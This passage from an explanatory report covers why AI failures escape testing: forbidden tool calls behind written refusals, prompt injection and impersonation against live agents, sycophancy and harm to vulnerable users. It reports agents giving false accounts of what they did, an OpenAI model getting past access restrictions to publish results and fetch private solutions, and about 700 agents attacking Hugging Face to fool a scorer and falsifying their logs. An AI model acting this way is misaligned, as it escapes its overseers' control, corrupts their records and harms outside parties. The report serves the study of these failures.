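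The tests covered GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5 in six regulated fields, including medicines, finance and law. Most requests were for forbidden data, often with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get a model past its safety training. Legitimate requests were included to check the scoring. The standing instructions were neutral, reminded the model to check that an action was authorised, or encouraged it to use tools. The tests produced 17,420 usable runs.

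Even with the safety reminder, the models refused in writing but still made a forbidden tool call in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs with forbidden requests. All six models did this at least occasionally. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs and also made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). The corresponding rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. A monitor that read only the replies would have classified all 211 of those GPT-5.2 runs as safe.

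Some of these cases may be milder than they sound. The researchers scored the final reply, which came after all the tool calls, so a model could have fetched a record and then refused to share it because it was sensitive. By definition, none of the 219 final replies contained the personal data the researchers had planted. Refusing at that stage is a partial success for a lookup, but it would be too late to stop a refund.

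In most unsafe runs, the model didn't refuse. Under neutral instructions, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 69% of runs with forbidden requests. In 21% of all such runs it made the call and then refused in writing, and in 46% it made the call and then displayed personal data. The other five models combined a written refusal with a forbidden call in less than 10% of runs under every set of instructions. A test of the replies would also have caught many of these failures, because the model simply complied.

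Under neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of this lead to Claude's tendency not to use tools, since it made no call in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. But in most of the fields, the scoring treated any call to a data tool as forbidden, so making no call was correct, and comparing only the runs with calls leaves out most of the runs that Claude got right.

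The study also tested software that blocks forbidden calls. Under neutral instructions, the software cut the share of runs that displayed personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the study could have missed a change smaller than about ten points.

### A refusal signal inside the model

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training mostly rewards good text, and that a model chooses its tool calls through a partly separate process. They measured only behaviour, so they can't test this with their data. Gupta and colleagues examined the internal workings of their five models.

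A language model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers at each stage of processing. Gupta and colleagues took these lists at the point where the model is about to reply and averaged them separately for harmful and harmless chat requests. They then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. The refusal signal is a single number that measures how far a prompt's list lies along that direction. Earlier research had found that such a direction controls refusal in chat models.

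The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in every model except Llama. In all five models, a weaker signal was associated with unsafe calls. In a random pair of one unsafe and one safe run, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

To test whether the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it to its level in the matching chat request. This prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had only about 40 unsafe runs. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call instead of a safe one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. In Mistral and Llama, strengthening the signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless tool use.

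"Refusal signal" is probably the wrong name in some models. If the direction produces refusals, deleting it should make a model refuse less. That happened in Command R, Mistral and Llama, but Qwen and Gemma refused more. In those two, the signal may reflect how harmful a request looks without driving the decision to refuse. A weaker signal may therefore explain part of the gap between chat and action in some models, but most of the gap remains unexplained.

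### Mock tools and older models

All three studies used mock tools, with no real money or patients involved. Real systems add logins and permission checks, which may stop a forbidden call or change what the model attempts. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a mock-up, so the measured rates could be higher or lower than in real use.

The percentages in these studies shouldn't be applied to current systems. Yu and colleagues used two old open models, and none of the five in *Behavior Beyond Text* had more than 70 billion parameters. Cartagena and Teixeira tested much stronger models, but OpenAI alone has released several since GPT-5.2. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that newer models still take actions they shouldn't, but this happened in ordinary coding work, so it is little evidence of whether current models act on requests they would refuse in chat.

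When a chatbot makes a forbidden payment, the failure is mostly an old one with new consequences. The chatbot complies with a request it should refuse, as chatbots did before they had tools. But the failure rate has to be measured again for actions, because the studies found no fixed relation between refusing in chat and refusing to act.

### Six agents with real accounts

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents that had working accounts instead of mock-ups. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, files and scheduled tasks. Each agent could run commands on its own virtual machine and had an email account, access to the group chat service Discord, and memory files that it could edit. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

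Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The paper describes eleven cases of failure, one of which happened after the two weeks, and five cases in which the attack did not work as planned. The researchers wanted to show that certain failures can happen, not to measure how often they do, and they did not document every unsuccessful attempt.

In the first case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner emailed it a secret and later pressed it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup, asked her to confirm, and then reset it. The agent lost access to its mail, and the owner had to reinstall the software. The agent had reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

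This kind of poor judgement existed before agents. A chatbot could have recommended the same reset, and a sensible reader would have ignored it. The false report is more serious coming from an agent, because people and later steps of the task rely on the agent's account of what it has done. A delete button might have prevented the episode, so the case is not evidence that every agent is deeply flawed.

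Another agent refused to give a researcher the social security number in one of its owner's emails. But when asked for the full email, it supplied the number along with bank and medical details. This failure requires only access to private data, so a chatbot that could read the mailbox but not act might have made the same mistake.

### Instructions in what the model reads

The courier's letter with a hidden instruction is an example of indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for attacks in which someone places instructions in a web page, email or document that a model will later read on another person's behalf. The model receives its standing instructions, the user's message and the retrieved text as one sequence of words, with no reliable way to tell which parts to obey. The researchers found that text on a web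 page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat even when the person viewing the page couldn't see it.

Chatbots became vulnerable to hidden instructions when they gained retrieval, before most could take actions. A chatbot that only reads web pages and writes replies can still be led to recommend a fraudulent site. With tools, the same instruction can trigger a payment. The underlying weakness is older than retrieval, since users could already talk models out of their instructions, but they had to take part in the conversation to do so. With retrieval, someone who hides an instruction in a web page can hijack a conversation between a shop's chatbot and a customer.

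*Agents of Chaos* describes a 2026 case that researchers staged on live accounts. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write rules for its Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added harmful instructions, presented as customs for special days. When prompted to check the rules, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down. After the researcher added a list of banned members and asked the agent to enforce the bans, it removed people from the server.

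An agent refused cruder attempts, which used encoded instructions, instructions inside an image and fake system commands, including more than 14 variations of one approach. It would have had an excellent score on a test made up of such attempts, but that test would not have revealed the problem with the shared document, and real attackers adapt when an approach fails.

According to Shapira and colleagues, better engineering would probably fix the missing workspace controls, but prompt injection may require a different design because current models handle instructions and data in the same form. Permission checks outside the model can still limit what a successful injection does.

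### Failures that stay in memory

If a chatbot has no memory between conversations, a customer who misleads it affects only that conversation, but if it has a lasting memory, the damage can carry over into later ones. One agent kept a link to a document of shared rules, so a researcher could change its later behaviour by editing the document, without having to persuade it again.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 leaves a bad instruction in the shop chatbot's memory, and each such instruction spoils the next 500 conversations before the staff notice. About 5% of all conversations then go wrong. A test that clears the memory before every conversation would catch at most the one in 10,000 that left the instruction, and might miss that one too if it looked harmless.

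Agents can also fail when they lack a record of earlier conversations. One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent detected that the account number didn't match and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, where it had no record of the mismatch, it accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted its own memory files and gave the researcher administrative access. Storing the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions would partly fix this on Discord, but not on services without such a number.

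Impostors could already fool chatbots, but lasting corruption of a chatbot's memory is a new kind of failure. To find it, the staff have to test the chatbot over a series of conversations with different people, without clearing its memory in between.

### Failures that spread between agents

The agent with the compromised rules also sent the link to a second agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to control both. Greshake and colleagues had warned in 2023 that injected instructions could spread like computer worms, for example through email assistants that both read and send messages.

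Such a failure dies out if each affected agent passes it to fewer than one other agent on average. If that average is 0.5, one successful attack reaches two agents in total on average (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If it is above one, the failure can keep spreading until few unaffected agents remain. Shapira and colleagues observed an agent passing on the link once, which is too little evidence to estimate the average. In another test, an agent recognised a message designed to spread itself and refused to publish it.

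Some failures require a second agent. When a researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages, the agents kept replying for at least nine days, using computing resources their owner was paying for.

Contact between agents can also help. One agent warned another that a researcher's requests for file access looked like manipulation, and the second agent adopted a stricter policy. But agreement between agents is weak evidence that they are right. Two agents received a message claiming that their owner's Discord account had been stolen, and both dismissed it and reassured each other. Both had checked the claim by asking that same account. If someone had stolen it, both agents would have been wrong for the same reason, like the program versions that failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

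A failure that spreads between agents is a new kind of failure, even when each step is an old one, such as believing a false message. Testing one agent alone can't reveal it. If the shop's courier starts using its own agent to answer claims, someone has to test the two agents together, but the shop controls only one of them.

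## Failures that came with long tasks and autonomy

When the shop's chatbot traces a lost parcel, it takes dozens of steps before anyone sees the result. It can go wrong at any step, and a series of permitted steps can add up to something the staff would not have allowed. A model that can work for hours may also succeed at forbidden things that earlier models gave up on. OpenAI had all of these problems in 2026, first with a single long-running model and then with hundreds of agents at once.

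### Small risks over many steps

Risks add up over the steps of a job just as they do over separate conversations. If each step has a 0.1% chance of failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is 3.9% for a 40-step parcel claim and 63% for a 1,000-step job. To reduce the risk for the 1,000-step job to 1%, the staff would have to cut the failure rate to one in 100,000 steps.

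Real steps aren't independent, partly because failures cluster in hard jobs. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, gave GPT-5 six attempts at each of a set of tasks that take a skilled human between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on only about one task in 64.

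The failure rate can also rise as a job goes on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. The invented cases below look almost the same in short jobs.

| How failures occur | 40-step jobs with a failure | 1,000-step jobs with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every step has a 0.1% failure rate | 3.9% | 63% |
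| A tenth of jobs have a 1% failure rate per step, the rest never fail | 3.3% | 10% |
| The rate rises steadily, averaging 0.1% over the first 40 steps | 3.9% | practically all |

The overall failure rate in 40-step tests would be little help to the staff in telling these cases apart. They could repeat the same jobs to see whether failures cluster, and record the step at which each failure happened to see whether the rate rises. But only long jobs can show whether the rate keeps rising.

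### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Errors also change in character as tasks get longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, generally gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. If the shop's chatbot always wrongly refunds the delivery charge, the error is all bias. If it refunds a different wrong amount each time, much of the error is variance.

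The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But when the researchers split each question's attempts into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half still had more scattered errors, although both halves were about equally accurate.

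A model that has gone wrong probably takes longer to finish, so length may be a symptom of the failure. With larger reasoning budgets, most of the models became slightly more consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally consistent or less so, though this result was less clear. The larger models still made fewer errors overall, so a larger share of error due to variance doesn't mean more failures.

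This is consistent with METR's finding that GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, because a model can fail a task six times in six different ways. It also means that one successful run of a long job is weak evidence to the shop about the next run. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that averaging many answers reduces variance, but the shop can't average forty refunds it has already paid.

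Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced models doing complex work will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a wrong goal. They tested only tasks with clear correct answers, and they warn that systematic error, or bias, could dominate if training rewards the wrong thing. OpenAI's incidents look more like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, because the models worked towards a goal persistently and often skilfully.

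### A failure that earlier models could not complete

OpenAI had built an internal model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured.

In one case, OpenAI was testing the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. It had been instructed to post the results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest rules required entrants to post them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the contest rules. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions meant to block outside access, then published the result. Earlier models had found no way past the restrictions and given up on that part of the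 task.

Choosing the wrong one of two conflicting instructions is an old kind of failure. The new element was the ability to carry it through. An ability-limited failure is one that a system is disposed to produce but can't yet complete, and its rate is a product:

rate of harm = rate of attempts × rate of success

Suppose a model attempts something forbidden in 10% of runs and never succeeds. A test of 1,000 runs finds no harm, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of harm. If the next model attempts it just as often and succeeds half the time, harm occurs in 5% of runs. Staff who counted only harm in the first test would have missed the roughly 100 attempts that could have warned them.

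A forecast based on counting attempts can still be too low. According to OpenAI, previous models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, while the new model often kept trying, so both factors in the product had risen.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

### When every step looks acceptable

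Suppose the shop's chatbot is allowed to look up an order, change a delivery address and send a replacement for a lost parcel. Each action is routine, but a thief who gets the chatbot to do all three gets free goods sent to his own address. With ten possible actions, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and 10⁴⁰ sequences of forty. Staff who test each of the ten actions individually will have tested almost none of these sequences.

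In another of OpenAI's cases, the long-running model had to solve a problem, noticed that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, and tried to retrieve them even though they were private. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, so it got around the check in a series of steps. OpenAI uses the case to show that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

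The model openly described what it was doing, to the user and in its written reasoning. Anyone who read the whole run could have caught it, but people delegate long tasks so they don't have to read every step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) notes that the short summary a user gets at the end can hide the moment the decisive action happened.

They also examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent had done, but only six clearly showed where a person or a rule could stop the agent before it acted. Outsiders can therefore learn much more about how agents are watched than about how they are stopped. Controls for stopping agents may not be rare, since companies may have some they don't publish.

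### The pause and the repairs

OpenAI paused internal access to the model after these incidents. It built new evaluations from the observed failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run, can pause it, and alerts the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and, without a good reason, connected to other machines belonging to its user and tried to connect to colleagues' machines. OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since then, although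 its models were involved in a much larger incident that same month.

OpenAI published no failure rates before or after the repairs, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. The replay also tested only situations that had already gone wrong. The case is stronger evidence for limited release. The evaluations missed the problems, but staff could find them and stop because few people had access and the company was monitoring their sessions.

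### How fast the limits on ability move

Some failures can't happen until models become more capable, and forecasting when they will happen requires a measure of ability. METR uses the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long a skilled human takes, not how long the model takes. To estimate the horizon, METR times people on a set of software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against task length.

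METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, a two-hour horizon grows to 16 hours in a year. If getting past a restriction is about as hard as one of METR's 16-hour tasks, the restriction might stop nearly every attempt one year and fail half the time the next.

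In early 2026, METR's tasks became too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

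METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential trend continues. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

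The time horizon is a rough guide even where METR can measure it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that horizons are much shorter on real work, which is messier than METR's tasks.

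A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to the reliability a shop needs. If the chance of failure were constant for each minute of task length, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. Because failures cluster, the real figure could be quite different. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones. For ability-limited failures, though, 50% is already a high success rate, because a thief who can get the chatbot to try again needs it to succeed only once.

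### Hundreds of agents acting together

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

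Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had worked out the answers by other means but expected the automatic scorer to check their method, so they looked for ways to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any check of the agents' methods, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

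The group reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. Some agents assigned work to others. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others to take such risks, seeking those with little computing budget left.

A large group of agents can also succeed where a single agent would probably fail. If one agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way into a system, the chance that at least one of 700 agents working independently finds it is 50%, and if that agent shares the method, all 700 have it. In the July attack, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, another confirmed it and posted it, and hundreds switched to the attack within hours. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, over 90% joined. Their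 reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

The incident also shows a problem with estimating failure rates from logs, because agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases found were small trials, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They also had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved, and they found errors in its work. The broad account is well supported, but the exact counts are less certain.

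### Weak containment or a new kind of failure

A sceptic could say that these incidents mostly show badly built tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing hacking exercises, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that they ran with reduced safeguards. The benchmark's authors estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible, which pushed agents towards cheating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write that company's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break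 things".

The sceptic is right that nobody can use a hacking test with safeguards switched off to estimate how often a shop's chatbot will attack another company. The agents' lack of malice matters less, because it doesn't change the fact that they broke in.

Weak containment doesn't explain why the agents kept trying to get out. Agents were already using an unauthorised message board in June. OpenAI erased it on July 6 and restarted the tests the next day, and agents set up new boards within about a day. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The long-running model that posted its results on GitHub wasn't doing a hacking exercise.

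Weak containment and growing ability can both explain the same failure. The restrictions around the contest entry were strong enough to stop earlier models, which gave up, but too weak to stop one that kept trying for an hour. A test of containment therefore applies only to models about as able and persistent as the ones tested, and to about as many of them working at once. If the shop replaces its model or starts running a hundred copies, the staff have to test the restrictions again, even if nobody has changed them.

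## Failures that only mass use reveals

A chatbot can show new failures after release, even if its model, tools and tasks are the same as in testing, because far more people use it. Some of them are in rare situations, which a bigger test would be more likely to include. Others are quite unlike the testers, so finding out how the chatbot responds to them requires different testers. A few use it so heavily that many of its failures may happen to them, which can be detected only by following the same person over many conversations.

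### Rare users among 800 million

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of serious mental distress. The numbers of people below are calculated from the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported, according to Raicu in *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
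|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because some people show more than one sign. For suicide, the share of messages includes both explicit and implicit signs, while the share of users covers only explicit ones.

OpenAI warns that the estimates may change a lot, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a good test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users. If it flags 0.07% of users, about 70% of those flags are wrong, and the real cases make up only about 0.02% of users, or roughly 180,000 people.

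Suppose the 0.07% figure is accurate and ChatGPT gives a dangerous reply each week to 1% of the people with signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 5,600 people. A trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users would include about seven people with such signs, and there is a 93% chance that none of them would get a dangerous reply. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the trial would need about 430,000 random users. If the testers recruited only people with such signs, 300 would be enough.

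Signs of psychosis or mania are harder to find by sampling messages than by sampling people, because people in a crisis also write about other things. Only about one in 10,000 messages shows such signs. If people in a crisis send as many messages as other users, about one in seven of their messages shows any sign of it.

OpenAI therefore also runs targeted tests, using more than 1,000 conversations for each of the three areas, chosen because they are likely to produce bad replies. As with red teaming, the error rates from these tests don't apply to ordinary use.

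### People unlike the testers

These calculations assume that the testers are a random sample of the public. In February 2023, Microsoft let a limited group of people try a chatbot in its search engine Bing and learned how much its own testing had left out. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reports that the chatbot compared one journalist to Hitler and told another that he did not love his wife.

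Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of blog posts, traces such replies to sessions of 15 or more questions, in which the model could lose track of what it was answering or copy the user's tone. Microsoft said internal testing would not typically find such long sessions. The company also had not fully foreseen that people would use the chatbot for "social entertainment".

However, long sessions were not especially rare. Microsoft found that about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, so a random sample of 1,000 chats would have contained about ten. Testers probably missed the problem because of how they used Bing, not because there were too few of them. More short searches would not have revealed it, but a few people told to talk to Bing about their lives for two hours might have found it.

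Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi played down the incidents as a "handful" among a million testers, but that million included people who had only short chats, such as asking for a recipe. If ten testers reported hostile replies, the overall rate was one in 100,000. If only 10,000 testers had the very long chats in which the problem arose, the rate among them was one in 1,000. The true rate could have been higher, since not everyone who gets a strange reply reports it.

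Mehdi also argued that a company can find only so much in a laboratory. Critics quoted by GBH thought more laboratory testing might have caught the problem. The critics have the better case for this failure, because long conversations were enough to produce it and Microsoft could have held those conversations itself. Microsoft limited sessions to five exchanges, then within days raised the limit to six after users asked for longer chats.

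Adult testers are also poor substitutes for children. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites one survey in which 13% of American teenagers said they used generative AI for emotional support, and another in which 52% said they regularly used AI for companionship. It also mentions the suicides of Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, who used Character.ai, and Adam Raine, aged 16, who used ChatGPT. Character.AI has since announced that it would end open-ended role play for users under 18.

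This evidence shows that many minors use chatbots for personal matters, but not how often the chatbots fail. A developer can't learn that from tests with adults either, just as the shop can't use old customer emails to judge how its chatbot handles late-night conversations with teenagers.

### Trial users who liked the failure

A trial can include the right people and still miss a failure if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

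OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model update that proved sycophantic. The standard test results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI sided with the trial users and completed the release on 25 April. Two days later it could see that the model's behaviour was wrong, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update.

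More trial users would not have helped, because the trial would have counted their approval of the failure as a success. Approval ratings also change little when a problem affects only a small group. Suppose the trial had 100,000 users, of whom 70 showed signs of psychosis or mania. Even if all 70 switched from approval to disapproval, overall approval would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, and a slight rise in approval among everyone else would hide the drop.

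The training had a similar weakness. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company also acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Flattery does more damage in those conversations than in an answer to a question about a spreadsheet.

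### Personal conversations with Claude

Much of this went unmeasured until Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to believe something false or to let Claude make their moral judgements or personal decisions for them. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the disempowerment potential of the rest from none to severe.

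Severe distortion of reality, such as confirming a user's belief in a plot against them, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, so a random sample of 1,000 would have a 47% chance of containing no example. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. Programmers who test a chatbot on their own work would therefore see very few such conversations.

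About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis. This figure is newer than OpenAI's but isn't comparable to it, because it counts conversations instead of people and covers many kinds of crisis.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their own values, often with regret. Ratings can thus reveal mistakes that users recognise, but a user who now believes in the plot will probably give a thumbs-up to the response that confirmed it.

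Some conversations showed signs of actual harm as well as the potential for it. Clear signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and clear signs of actions that went against the user's own values appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these are underestimates, because people who later regret something may never return to say so. The count of severe cases, however, could be too high. The grader came within one level of the human rating over 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are adjacent levels, so a grader could meet that standard while confusing the two.

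Among the rated conversations, potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. The researchers couldn't say why. Claude's behaviour may have changed, users may have become more open about their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### A few people with very long conversations

Failures that happen mostly to the same few people are easy to miss. If 100,000 users hold about a million conversations and 1,000 go wrong, the overall failure rate is about 0.1%, however the failures are distributed. In one case, everyone holds ten conversations and the failures fall at random. In another, twenty people hold a hundred conversations each, half of which go wrong, while everyone else has ten good ones. A trial that follows 1,000 random users would record about ten failures in the first case. In the second,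 it would have an 82% chance of including none of the twenty and recording no failures.

Repeated conversations with the same testers also add less evidence than their number suggests. If n conversations come from people who hold m each, the number of independent conversations that would be equally informative is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same person. It is 0 if they are no more alike than conversations with different people, and 1 if they always turn out the same. With ρ at 0.1, 10,000 conversations from 100 testers provide only as much information as about 920 conversations with different people.

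Moore and colleagues studied people at the far end of this range. They collected the chat logs of 19 people, many from a support group, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed with the researchers' labels almost as well as the researchers agreed with one another.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Over 80% of the chatbots' messages had signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbots presented themselves as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. The chatbots encouraged self-harm too, but much less often.

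These percentages describe 19 people, not chatbot users in general. If ρ were 0.1 and the logs were equally long, all those messages would give about as much information as 190 messages from different people. The researchers kept only logs with evidence of delusions, so the study can show what happens in such conversations but not how often they happen.

Messages that expressed romantic interest, or in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or longer conversations may allow more time for romance to develop. Safeguards may also weaken as a conversation grows. Consistent with this, Sharma and colleagues found that in most groups of conversations with reality distortion, the problem got worse as the conversation went on.

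Existing datasets are a poor source of tests for this. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that general collections of chat logs don't capture vulnerable people's long conversations and emotional dynamics. WildChat, for instance, contains mostly short conversations.

OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 models stayed over 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations it built. If the failure rate were 5% per conversation and failures were independent, a person who held ten such conversations would have about a 40% chance of at least one failure. Someone who returns every night may also carry a false belief from one conversation into the next, which a test of separate conversations doesn't measure.

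### Training that finds the susceptible minority

Developers can miss rare users by chance, but training can also produce a model that fails mainly with a small group and behaves well with everyone else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one version of a therapy chatbot setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and only 2% of them gave good ratings to replies that encouraged it.

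The model learned to use the background information it had about each user to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. This information described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without such descriptions. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

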